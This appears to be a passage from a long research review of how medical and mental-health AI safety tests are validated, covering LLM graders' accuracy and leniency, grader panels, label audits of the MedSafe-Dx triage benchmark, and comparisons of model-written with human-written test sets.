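| Safe dialogues | 9 | 23 | 24 |
| Passed by the grader | 4 (44%) | 9 (39%) | 8 (33%) |

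GPT-4o mini, the grader, flagged most of the dialogues that the experts considered safe. A grader that called everything harmful would have agreed with expert A on 82 of 91 dialogues, three more than GPT-4o mini. The sensitivity figure covers any score of 2 or more, and a 2 means "minimal concern", so it does not measure how well the grader recognises severe harm.

Low specificity is especially a problem when a test retries failed attacks. MHSafeEval revises an attack up to five times and stops as soon as the grader reports harm. If a grader passes a safe dialogue only 40% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of five safe dialogues 99% of the time. The errors are unlikely to be independent, and the 40% comes from a couple of dozen dialogues at most. Still, false alarms could account for some of the attacks' very high success rates, which ranged from 91% to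 nearly 100% across eight chatbots. When a second grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, rescored the chatbots' replies for harm, it agreed with the first only 41% to 62% of the time, depending on the chatbot.

A grader can also look good because the test cases are easy. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) report an AUC of 0.98 for the grader in their audit of nine chatbots. The AUC is the probability that the grader gives a randomly chosen bad reply a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. The researchers produced the test replies by giving Grok-4 the definition of a risk from the grader's own rubric and asking for a reply that would score 1 or 10, so the good and bad replies should have been easy to tell apart.

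Ordinary replies were harder to grade. When 27 doctors rated 375 exchanges from the audit, the correlation between a doctor's score and the grader's was 0.49. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was 0.41, so the grader agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did. This supports the grader, but the doctors disagreed so much that matching them is not a demanding standard. The researchers also picked similar numbers of exchanges from each of the grader's ten score levels, which is a good way to include bad replies but usually produces a higher correlation than a sample of mostly harmless ones. They do not report how many of the doctors' worst-rated replies the grader caught.

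The doctors and the grader saw one user message and one reply at a time. The widower's conversation would probably look fine in that format, because the danger is only visible when someone reads his messages together. A separate grader scored whole conversations. Its scores agreed fairly well with those of a psychiatrist (an intraclass correlation of 0.73), but the psychiatrist had helped develop the framework.

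Weilnhammer and colleagues found that model graders gave their own replies lower risk scores than other graders did. This difference did not clearly determine the ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked safest, with an average risk score of 1.02, when Claude models simulated the users and graded the replies. When GPT-5 did both, the score rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 of the next-best chatbot in the original audit.

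### High correlation with a lenient grader

The correlation with the doctors shows whether doctor and grader rank replies similarly, but not whether one of them is more lenient, because the researchers first subtracted each doctor's average score.

Model graders can be more lenient than experts even when their ratings correlate strongly with the experts' ratings. *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in July 2024 on SIRI-2, a standard test for counsellors. The test has 24 remarks by suicidal patients, each with two possible replies, and the test-taker rates each reply from −3 (highly inappropriate) to +3 (highly appropriate). GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with those of expert suicidologists, but it rated 40 of the 48 replies more favourably than they did. Claude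 3.5 Sonnet did so for 39 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 36.

GPT-4o's ratings were 0.87 points higher than the experts' on average. If any reply scoring above zero passes, a shift of that size would pass many replies that experts consider slightly inappropriate, even if the grader ranked the replies almost perfectly. Human professionals also depart from the experts on this test. GPT-4o's total deviation was similar to that of counsellors with a master's degree, and Claude's was smaller than that of any group in the earlier studies that McBain and colleagues list. All three models are long out of date, so the size of the bias is weak evidence about current graders. The bias would be easy to detect in a newer grader by comparing average scores as well as rankings.

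### When the failure is something missing

Many severe failures, like the reply to the widower, are omissions. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real cases in which a primary-care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Omissions, such as not ordering a critical test, made up 50.2% of all harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones.

The test's design explains part of that, because even a control that picked its recommendations at random had a share of 63.9%. But another control shows why omissions matter. It recommended only reassurance, so it never suggested a harmful treatment, yet it made 29 severe errors, compared with about 12 for the best model.

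NOHARM finds omissions with a checklist. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the 100 cases, including how much harm would result from omitting an appropriate one. An omission is an appropriate action on the list that the model did not recommend. The list could have gaps, since eight language models proposed the actions before physicians merged and reviewed them. If none of the eight proposed a necessary test, that test may be missing from the list, and no model would lose marks for leaving it out. Several of the eight were also among the models under test.

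The study measures omissions by models that give advice, not whether graders notice them. Ghafouri cites a 2026 study by Fox and colleagues in which graders of AI-written clinical notes detected added or altered content but were close to chance at detecting omissions. In Ghafouri's own results, graders flagged 95% of the trajectories with a skipped lab check. But paired discrimination for this error was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals, in which the agent had done the check.

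Graders can do much better when the rubric names what might be missing. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 64 chatbot responses to messages based on published case descriptions of people with psychosis. The models answered seven yes-or-no questions about each response. The best grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a kappa of 0.75 overall with the consensus of two human raters, and 1.00 on whether the response failed to suggest professional help.

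The hardest question was whether the response encouraged or embellished the delusion. On this question, a majority vote of the three graders had a kappa of only 0.34. Encouraging or embellishing a delusion can be the more dangerous failure. When one message described hostile forces trying to kill the user, Llama suggested a protective barrier, which "could be a physical or metaphysical barrier". The study reports only kappa, so it is unclear whether the graders missed such responses or flagged too many others. The two human raters had no clinical training, although clinicians helped write the questions.

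A vague reply is harder to classify than a missing referral. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated emergency patients who press an AI doctor for a scan, antibiotics or opioids they do not need. A panel of three models voted on whether the AI doctor gave in, refused appropriately, refused badly or avoided the issue. Two physicians judged 95 of the same conversations. The panel's agreement with the two physicians on whether the AI doctor had given in (kappa 0.96 and 0.94) was as good as the physicians' agreement with each other.

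The physicians put 5 and 10 of the conversations in the "avoided" category, while the panel put none there. The panel counted 53 as appropriate refusals, compared with the physicians' 47 and 42. Since everyone gave nearly the same number for "gave in", the panel must have counted most of the evasive conversations as appropriate refusals. This doesn't affect the main result, but a developer who reported the panel's share of appropriate refusals would make the AI doctor look better than the physicians thought it was. Evasion is fairly harmless in these scenarios because the patients have no warning signs of serious illness, but it could be the main failure with a suicidal user.

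Experts also find such failures hard to judge. In one MHSafeEval example, a client says that overdosing isn't really dangerous, and the counsellor only asks what makes them feel that way. The counsellor says nothing false but leaves a dangerous belief uncorrected. The MHSafeEval experts agreed least on three types of failure, including this one. In all three, the counsellor goes along with a problem instead of causing it.

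The widower's case would be easier to grade if the rubric included an item on whether the chatbot checked for suicidal thoughts. But that item belongs in the rubric only if the pipeline has identified the conversation as a possible crisis, and some tests also use a model for that step.

### When a model labels the test set

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues) drew two random samples from about 239,000 messages in 12 public mental-health datasets. Four experts and three models sorted the 206 messages in the first sample into six types of crisis or "no crisis". GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts more than the other two models did, with an average kappa of 0.645. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.553. GPT-4o mini then labelled the 2,046 messages in the second sample, which became the test set. The researchers dropped two messages that got a different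 label on each of three runs.

Overall agreement is a reasonable basis for choosing a labeller, but it depends mostly on the common categories. In the test set, GPT-4o mini labelled 60% of messages "no crisis", 21 (1.0%) "violent thoughts" and 19 (0.9%) "risk-taking behaviours". If the first sample had a similar mix, it contained about two messages of each of these two rare types, and a model could have mislabelled all of them and still had the highest kappa.

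GPT-4o mini shows signs of a problem with risk-taking crises. When one expert chose that label, another expert chose "no crisis" 36% of the time. The rate was 52% between an expert and GPT-4o mini. The model did slightly better than the experts on anxiety crises, with 42% against 50%. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the model largely reproduces the experts' uncertainty. That seems right for anxiety, but the model may be adding its own errors for risk-taking, though there are too few messages to be sure.

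Any crisis that the model labelled "no crisis" is mixed in with 1,231 other messages, which an expert would have to reread to find it. Running the model again would not help much, since its three runs agreed almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.94).

A wrong label also affects the grading, because the grader uses the part of the scoring guide for the labelled type of crisis. GPT-4o mini was the labeller, the grader and one of the five chatbots tested. If it misses a danger in a message, it could give the wrong label, write a poor response and then approve it. It does not seem to have favoured itself overall, since it was one of the three chatbots with markedly more unsafe responses, but that result covers only the failures it could recognise.

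GPT-4o mini's grades were within one point of the experts' grades on a five-point scale 84% of the time, while the two experts were within one point of each other 95% of the time. The model scored responses too high about as often as too low, so it was not lenient on average. The researchers do not break this comparison down by type of crisis.

### Panels of graders

Developers often try to make up for the weaknesses of a single grader by having several vote. In these studies, combining graders brought little or no improvement. In the psychosis study, a vote of three graders had a kappa of 0.74, while the best of them alone had 0.75. In the crisis study, the average score of three graders came within one point of the experts 77% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o mini alone. Ghafouri's six graders scored 0.85 together, compared with 0.81 for the best of them alone.

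One reason is that a panel can include members that are worse than the best one. Another is that graders make the same mistakes. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of r, a common approximation for the number of independent graders they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If graders have the average correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found, ten of them are equivalent to about 3.5 independent graders, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to fewer than five. By this formula, the nine graders that were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones must have had a higher correlation, nearly 0.4.

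An average correlation can make a panel of graders look more useful than it is for severe cases. If three graders each catch 80 of 100 severe failures and their misses are independent, a majority vote catches about 90. Now suppose all three miss the same 15 failures, in which users never mention the danger. Each grader still catches 80, but the majority catches only about 84 if their other misses are independent, and adding graders that miss the same 15 can't raise the total above 85.

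Changing the voting rule does not remove that limit. If one flag is enough to fail a response, the three independent graders catch 99 of the 100 failures, while the three with the shared blind spot still catch only 85. The rule also causes more false alarms. If the graders' errors are independent and each has a specificity of 95%, the panel would flag about 14 of every 100 safe responses, compared with fewer than one under a majority vote.

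In the emergency-patient study, majority voting among three graders corrected one model's undercount but also discarded another model's reports of evasive replies. GPT-4o mini decided that the AI doctor had given in to the patient in 35 of the 95 conversations, while the two physicians counted 43 and 42. On its own it would have missed at least seven, but the other two graders outvoted it. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the replies in seven conversations evasive, a number between the two physicians' counts. GPT-4o mini and Grok-4 Fast never used that category, so none of Gemini's seven votes could win a majority. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of the panel. Keeping each grader's votes and sending a person any conversation on which one grader disagreed would have preserved Gemini's reports.

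Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another similar grader. Ghafouri's rule-based checker raised detection by ten percentage points over the graders' majority vote because it caught errors they tended to miss. For crisis conversations, the closest equivalent might be a list of specific questions, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicidal thoughts, and a person who decides which conversations the list applies to.

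### Testing whether graders get worse as the stakes rise

According to Ghafouri, a scoping review of medical graders that introduced the MedJUDGE framework found gaps in how researchers validate graders and check them for bias. None of the studies above can separate the severity of a failure from its type. Ghafouri's graders did well on the most severe errors, but that may only mean they are good at spotting wrong doses.

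A test of severity calibration could keep the type of error the same and change only the harm it would do. Under Ghafouri's rules, an agent that fails to replace a patient's magnesium makes an error of the highest severity if the level is below 1.0 mg/dL, and a less serious one if the level is only slightly low. The test could use both cases, with otherwise identical trajectories and a correct version of each to measure false alarms. In a mental-health test, the same inadequate reply could follow two versions of a conversation, one with a user who is stressed and one with a user who is suicidal but says so only indirectly. A well-calibrated grader should rate the reply to the suicidal user as worse.

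Such a test needs a larger number of severe failures than these studies have used. Ghafouri, for example, had 12. To show with 95% confidence that a grader catches at least 95% of severe failures, a researcher would need to test it on 59 of them and find no misses, or on more if it misses any.

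## Label audits: what checking a triage benchmark case by case found

Even a perfect grader gives wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. This problem is easy to study in MedSafe-Dx, a test of medical triage, because a program rather than a model compares the answers with the key. Any unfair verdict must therefore come from the labels or the scoring rules. The developers also published a detailed record of what they found when they checked the key.

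*MedSafe-Dx (v0)* (Van Oyen and Mirza-Haq, 2026) describes the first version of the benchmark, from January. The target reads a summary of a patient's age, sex, symptoms and medical history, suggests diagnoses, and decides whether to escalate the case beyond routine care at that visit, for example with a scan or a same-day referral.

### One severity per condition

The patients come from a simulator, not a language model. *DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) used it to create about 1.3 million patients across 49 conditions. For each patient, the simulator picks a condition, then draws symptoms and medical history from a knowledge base, mostly independently of one another. A rule-based diagnosis engine then lists the conditions the patient might have. If the list omits the true condition, the simulator discards the patient, so some patients with few typical symptoms are never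 included in a test.

DDXPlus gives each condition a severity from 1 (most severe) to 5, which applies to every patient with that condition. In the first version of MedSafe-Dx, a patient counted as needing escalation if any of the engine's top three diagnoses had a severity of 1 or 2. According to Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx publication tables (v0)*, 156 of the 250 patients met this rule, 76 of them only because of their second or third diagnosis.

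GPT-5.2 ranked first in January with a safety pass rate of 97.6%. It also escalated 71.3% of the patients who, according to the answer key, did not need escalation, but this did not lower its pass rate.

### What the audit found

Clinicians noticed that many of the models' answers that were marked wrong looked reasonable. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* (2026) reports the audit that followed. Two language models judged 150 cases without seeing the true condition or the benchmark's label, and the developers settled the 28 disagreements between them. The resulting reference labels were "escalate" for 110 cases, "routine" for 32 and "uncertain" for 8.

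The benchmark's labels disagreed with the reference on 37 of the 142 decided cases (26%).

| Cause of the disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| Patients with the same condition differed in severity | 25 |
| The diagnosis engine suggested a danger that the symptoms did not support | 5 |
| The conversion from codes to text garbled a finding | 3 |
| Nobody could have named the condition from the summary | 2 |
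| The case was ambiguous | 2 |

These errors had a large effect on the verdicts. A model received the heaviest penalty, a "full miss", if it failed to flag any serious danger in a patient who needed escalation. Seven models received 156 such penalties, but the reference confirmed only 89 of those answers (57.1%) as unsafe. The models gave 325 unsafe answers, and the benchmark passed or did not score 140 of them (43.1%). It also did not score 34 of the 110 cases that the reference escalated.

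The strongest models lost most of their points on answers that were safe according to the reference. One such answer flagged a possible tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, in a patient with tearing chest pain. GPT-5.6 Terra was penalised for 66 answers, but only 16 were unsafe according to the reference. The reference confirmed one of the model's nine full misses.

### A patient with anaemia and black stools

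Anaemia is usually mild in DDXPlus, and many patients with it need only routine care. One patient in the audit also had black stools, which can indicate bleeding in the stomach or upper bowel, and took a blood thinner, which makes bleeding harder to stop. The case was still labelled benign because the underlying condition was anaemia, so the answer key counted routine care as correct and escalation as an error.

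Under the new version's rule for such patients, black, tarry stools or vomited blood make the case serious, whatever the underlying condition. A target passes if it flags a danger such as bleeding in the upper gut or acute blood loss. It loses seven points if it recommends routine care and one if it flags only the anaemia. The rule applies to 5,948 of the 109,938 adults in the DDXPlus test data, and blinded reviewers later agreed with it in all 32 new cases they checked.

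If a patient with anaemia feels faint but has no sign of bleeding, the developers leave the case out because the right answer depends on a blood test that the summary does not include. An uncomplicated case of anaemia keeps its benign label.

The 26% error rate probably does not apply to model-written tests because, unlike the simulator, a language model can adjust a case to the requested severity. But the main cause of the errors also affects pipelines that copy the label from the request. If someone asks for ten low-severity conversations about grief and one turns out like the widower's, the label "low" is wrong in the same way as the anaemia label.

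Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found similar causes of label errors in seven benchmarks outside medicine. The most common was a mechanical rule that marked an answer correct based on how the developers had constructed the item. Other causes were errors copied from an older dataset and questions without a single best answer.

### The repair and its two rounds of checks

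Cortico Health Technologies replaced the old rule with 24 rules that look at each patient's findings. A rule may change a label only if a program can apply it, the developers can explain why DDXPlus is wrong, and a medical source supports the change. Otherwise, the developers set the case aside. Four AI reviewers then read the sources, and the developers narrowed or changed the citations of 12 of the rules.

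The rules now agreed with the reference on nearly all the audited cases they kept, but the developers had used those cases to design the rules. So the developers froze the rules, wrote down what would count as success, and drew 250 cases nobody had read. Two language models reviewed the new cases without seeing the true conditions or the rules.

The first round failed three of the criteria. Much of the problem was in cases where the patient had a benign condition and only the diagnosis engine had suggested a serious one. These cases counted as serious under the rules, but the reviewers escalated only 12 of 20. The developers set the whole group aside and drew another 250 cases.

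| Criterion | Required | Round 1 | Round 1 without that group | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that agree with the reference | 90% | 92.3% | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| Kappa between the two reviewers | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Full misses confirmed as unsafe | 75% | 73.4% | 88.7% | 84.3% |

In round 1, overall label agreement was above the required level even though agreement in one group was 60%. The developers noticed this only because they had also set a minimum for each group. The fourth column shows that most of the improvement in label agreement came from excluding that group. Excluding it was still more honest than inventing a narrower rule to fit 20 known cases.

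Round 2 met five of the six criteria. It failed the sixth because of a rule that escalated patients who felt faint or breathless and might be pregnant. The reviewers agreed with the rule in only seven of nine cases, and the developers removed it.

### Cleaning removed the harder cases

The final rules excluded 26,526 of the 109,938 adults (24%). Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* explains that the benchmark excludes contentious cases to prioritize consensus over breadth. In the audit, 27.0% of the models' answers on the excluded cases were unsafe according to the reference, compared with 14.8% on the kept cases. If the audit is representative, the unsafe rate across all adults would be about 17.7%, so the exclusions lower it by about three percentage points.

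The effect is greater for the best models. The two strongest gave unsafe answers two to four times as often on the excluded cases as on the kept ones. If a model gave unsafe answers on 3% of the kept cases and 12% of the excluded cases, which are a quarter of the total, more than half of its unsafe answers would be on the excluded cases.

The cleaning rules keep 98.9% of the patients who have a dangerous condition. They remove patients with apparently mild conditions who might be seriously ill. For example, they exclude bronchitis patients who are very short of breath, because these patients might have pneumonia and the summary lacks the oxygen level and breathing rate that would help show whether they do. They also exclude 97% of the patients with localized swelling, most of whom have a history of heart, liver or kidney disease. The excluded patients resemble the ambiguous cases in AcuityBench.

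Some of the excluded cases may have had a clear answer. In round 2, the reviewers reached a decision on all 46 excluded cases they read and escalated 38 of them. Over both rounds, they escalated 11 of 12 patients with a new HIV infection, but the developers still exclude this condition because they have not found a rule that a program can apply and that a source supports.

The alternative is to keep such patients and score whether the target asks for the fact that decides the case. The first version let models mark the information as insufficient and suggest a question or test, but scored neither. GPT-5.2 marked the information as insufficient for 97.2% of the patients, so that mark alone would be useless as a score.

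### Who wrote the reference labels

AI models, including some in the ranking, did most of the work on the reference. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which rank second and fourth on the new version, reviewed the cases, and Fable also settled disagreements between the two in both validation rounds. Claude Opus 5.5, which ranks first, helped the developers draft the rules and settle the disagreements in the original audit. Cortico Health Technologies discloses this and marks the three models' results until someone outside the ranking has checked the reference. A review by clinicians is under way.

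If these models share a blind spot, the rules, the reference and the top-ranked answers may all contain the same mistake, and 96.6% agreement would not reveal it. The effect on the ranking is unclear. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no part in the labelling, scored five points lower than Opus, but that difference could be due to chance.

Cortico also sells clinical software, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject, although none of the 20 ranked models is its own. In the audit, the company is unusually open about its failures, including those that made its first leaderboard look bad. GPT-5.2 has since dropped from first place to ninth, but the scoring, the cases and the competing models changed along with the labels, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of the label errors.

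### Earlier audits of general benchmarks

MedSafe-Dx follows several audits of benchmarks outside safety testing. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects that was then a standard way to compare models. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 questions per subject to produce MMLU-Redux. Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained errors, but in virology 57% did. About a third of the virology questions had the wrong answer in the key.

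Many of the mislabeled questions were easy, such as one on what a pandemic is, so difficulty does not explain the errors. Gema and colleagues suspect that someone converted a textbook badly. The errors also changed the rankings. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th in virology on all the questions but tied for first on those without errors.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned parts of 15 older benchmarks and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. Developers had largely stopped using the originals because models scored around 95% and the remaining mistakes were supposedly label errors. The researchers gave the questions to several models, reread every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong labels and removed badly written questions.

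Flawed questions accounted for about half of the models' apparent mistakes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and for more than half in eight of the 14 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. The other half of the GSM8K mistakes were real, so the developers had been dismissing real failures as noise. Dangerous answers could be missed in the same way on a safety test with a 95% pass rate.

The method has two drawbacks for safety tests. It removes ambiguous questions, which does little harm in a maths benchmark, but a patient with an ambiguous complaint still needs an answer. It also misses any label error that every model repeats, as Vendrow and colleagues point out. If the key labels an emergency as mild and every model does too, nobody rereads the case.

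Audits can introduce errors too. Vendrow and colleagues checked 100 of the maths questions in MMLU-Redux and disagreed with its experts on only one, where an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

In a more recent audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,500 very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 as correct, repaired 1,143 and published the other 689 as a separate set, noting why each was in doubt and what expertise was needed to resolve it. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the verified version. A triage benchmark could publish its set-aside cases in the same way, so that other researchers can test models on them.

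### Why difficult test sets collect wrong labels

Developers often make a benchmark harder by keeping only the items that current models fail. The guidelines for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), for example, required reviewers to discard any exact-match question that a model had answered correctly. But a model is also marked wrong when its answer is right and the key is wrong, so this filter selects for label errors.

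Suppose that 50 of 1,000 cases have a wrong label. A model fails 10% of the correctly labelled cases and disagrees with the label on 80% of the mislabelled ones. A stricter filter keeps only the cases that three models all fail, which are 2% of the correctly labelled cases and 70% of the mislabelled ones.

| Cases kept | Correct label | Wrong label | Share with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 950 | 50 | 5% |
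| One model fails | 95 | 40 | 30% |
| Three models all fail | 19 | 35 | 65% |

In general,

share wrong after filtering = share wrong before × share of wrong labels kept / share of all cases kept.

Better models make the problem worse, because they make fewer real mistakes but still disagree with the wrong labels.

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on 50,000 photographs that people had relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the photographs, but 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 image classifiers failed were mislabelled. Only 11% of those 1,892 showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier recognised, which is the kind of image a difficulty filter is meant to find.

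Coding benchmarks have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

A careful check after filtering can prevent this. For ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that had fooled a classifier, people picked out the clear images after the filtering. Guo found wrong labels in about 10% of a sample, no more than in the original collection. But the human check may also have excluded ambiguous images, as the cleaning of MedSafe-Dx excluded ambiguous patients.

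Filtering affects the two kinds of label error in a safety test differently. If a mild case is labeled an emergency, good models fail it by recommending routine care, and the filter keeps it. The filter discards an emergency labeled mild if the models make the same mistake, because their answers match the key. A conversation like the widower's, labeled "low", could disappear from the test this way.

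Items that many models fail are therefore a good place to look for label errors. Land and Bikel compared the answers of 114 models and flagged items on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. A language model reviewed the 200 most suspicious items and judged that 95% had a wrong label. But Land and Bikel had to leave out items on which all the generative models gave the same answer, and many of these came from safety tests.

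Two groups of cases in MedSafe-Dx still merit such a check. All 18 models other than the two Llama models escalated at least 15 of the 18 patients with localized swelling labeled benign in the new key, and 12 escalated at least 17 of the 18 with bronchitis. These two groups may account for up to half of the 72 benign cases that Claude Opus 5.5 escalated. The models may all be overcautious, or some of the labels may be wrong. A clinician could find out by rereading the 36 short summaries.

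## Comparison studies: do model-written and human-written tests reach the same verdict?

An audit can find wrong labels, but a test with perfect labels can still be too easy. To check for this, researchers run the same target models on a model-written test and a human-written test that cover the same material. They can then check whether the model-written items are valid, whether they are as hard as the human-written ones, and whether both tests rank the targets in the same order. A valid test that is far too easy may still rank every target correctly. Developers can use such a test to choose between two models, but not to estimate how often either one fails.

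### Valid questions, higher scores

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, used GPT-4 Turbo to rebuild two human-written reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a target can interpret negation, and DROP tests whether it can count, compare and calculate with facts from a passage. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about the original passages, along with small edits that test whether a target detects what has changed.

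Getting valid questions from the model took a lot of work. The instructions for human writers produced poor results when given to the model, so the researchers wrote new prompts. They had the model write eight questions per passage and kept the first one that passed a series of automatic filters. One of the researchers then judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid, although the DROP prompt had scored 100% on a trial sample of only 16.

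Sixteen language researchers also compared generated items with the originals. They considered 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58.1% of the human-written ones. For DROP, the figures were 81.2% and 78.1%. By that standard the generator did at least as well as people, but the tested models' scores point to a different conclusion.

| Target | DROP, human-written | DROP, model-written | CondaQA, human-written | CondaQA, model-written |
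|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 37.2 | 47.7 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 41.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 51.2 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 39.5 | 38.6 |

The DROP scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely an answer matches the correct one. The CondaQA scores are the percentage of questions that a target answered correctly for all four versions of a passage.

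On DROP, all five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the model-written questions than on the human-written ones, but their ranking did not change. On CondaQA, Llama ranked first on the human-written questions and last on the model-written ones. The percentages are consistent with about 44 questions from each source, which means Llama solved about 22 of the human-written questions and 16 of the model-written ones. Chance may explain part of that difference, and which company made the generator may explain some of the rest. All three OpenAI models did better on the questions written by OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and the other two models did worse, but this is weak evidence because only five models were tested.

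Gill and colleagues suggest that generated items follow the guidelines closely but lack the variety that makes human questions hard. The procedure probably also made the generated questions easier. The people who wrote DROP had to find questions that an older reading model could not answer, while the generator had no such requirement. The researchers also kept only generated questions on which at least two of three people gave the same answer, which would have removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones, much as the cleaning of MedSafe-Dx did with patient cases.

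### Good rankings from easy questions

Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, report a better result for rankings. They had models write questions about passages from 12 existing question sets, then ranked 13 models on the new questions and on the originals. When five models wrote the multiple-choice questions, the correlation between the new and original results was 0.91 for rankings and 0.74 for scores.

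For open-ended questions, the rank correlation dropped to 0.61. This drop matters for safety tests, in which chatbots usually answer in their own words, although Majurski and Matuszek state that the format does not change their findings. The results also depended on which model wrote the questions. Gemma 3 27B alone reached 0.85 on open-ended questions, while GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that nearly every model scored close to 100%. The ranking from those multiple-choice questions still had a correlation of 0.75 with the original, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.28.

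The easiest questions tended to be long, with extra detail that helped the target find the answer. In CondaQA, however, the human-written questions were longer, so length alone does not make a question easy. A simulated patient who lists every relevant symptom would make an emergency easier to recognize, just as the extra detail made those questions easier to answer.

This method may work less well in a safety test. A model had rewritten most of the human questions and supplied the incorrect answer options, so the two sets were not fully independent. The 13 models ranged from very small ones to GPT-4.1, and models that differ this much are easy to rank. In a separate trial with textbooks, the researchers found that 111 of 120 generated questions were well formed and had the right answer. The resulting 7.5% error rate would be too high for a test of targets that rarely fail.

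Neither study included a severe safety case. The closest material was two sets of questions, one on biomedical research and one on computer security. Reading tests also differ from crises in that the passage contains the answer, whereas the danger in the widower's conversation comes from what he leaves out.

### Self-harm questions from three sources

In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a safety topic. Their system, built at Google, divides a topic into three levels of subtopics, searches the web for documented examples and writes queries based on what it finds. They compared these queries with human-written ones from published datasets and with "generic" ones that a model wrote from a simple prompt. The table shows how often four unnamed models failed, according to a model grader.

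| Target | Self-harm: human | Self-harm: generic | Self-harm: NodeSyn | Medical: human | Medical: generic | Medical: NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |

The generic queries had the lowest failure rate in seven of the eight comparisons, and NodeSyn had the highest in all eight. How a model generates the queries therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether a model or a person writes them. The highest ratio in the paper's abstract, a failure rate up to five times that of human-written tests, comes from Model C on self-harm. For the other models on self-harm, the ratio was between 1.6 and 3.1, and for Model B on medical advice, the two rates were almost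 equal.

On self-harm, NodeSyn's queries ranked the four models in the same order as the human-written queries. On medical advice, Model C was the safest on human-written queries and the second worst on NodeSyn's. Model B was the worst on human-written queries but tied for safest on the generic ones, so a developer using only the generic queries would have judged it one of the safest.

Nobody knows the true failure rate, so a test with a higher failure rate is not necessarily more accurate. The grader was also wrong in 60 of 700 checked verdicts (8.6%), an error rate several times the lowest failure rates in the table. Rashid and colleagues ran three separate safety classifiers on the self-harm answers, and two of them flagged more violations after generic queries than after human-written ones, the reverse of the main grader's result. All three flagged the most violations after NodeSyn's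 queries, though for one of them the margin was only 4.21% to 4.16%.

Self-harm is a severe topic, but the study does not divide its queries by severity. The subtopics that produced the most failures for Model B involved researchers and healthcare professionals as users, not people at risk. Answers that encouraged self-harm and answers that left out necessary help resources both counted as failures. The results show that a careful generator can find more failures than a human-written dataset, but they do not show whether it writes a convincing suicidal user.

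### One asthma case and a tenfold gap

Two triage studies seem to show that clinicians write much harder emergencies than models do. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product in January 2026 on clinician-written vignettes (short case descriptions). The product under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies. In the other study, 15 chatbots under-triaged only 5.5% of the model-written psychiatric emergencies described earlier.

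The 51.6% is 33 of 64 responses, all from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Each scenario had versions with and without test results, and each version had 16 variants that changed details such as the patient's race or access to care. A peer reviewer objected that these variants hardly affected the answers, so the study contained far fewer real tests than its 960 responses suggest. During the review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta.

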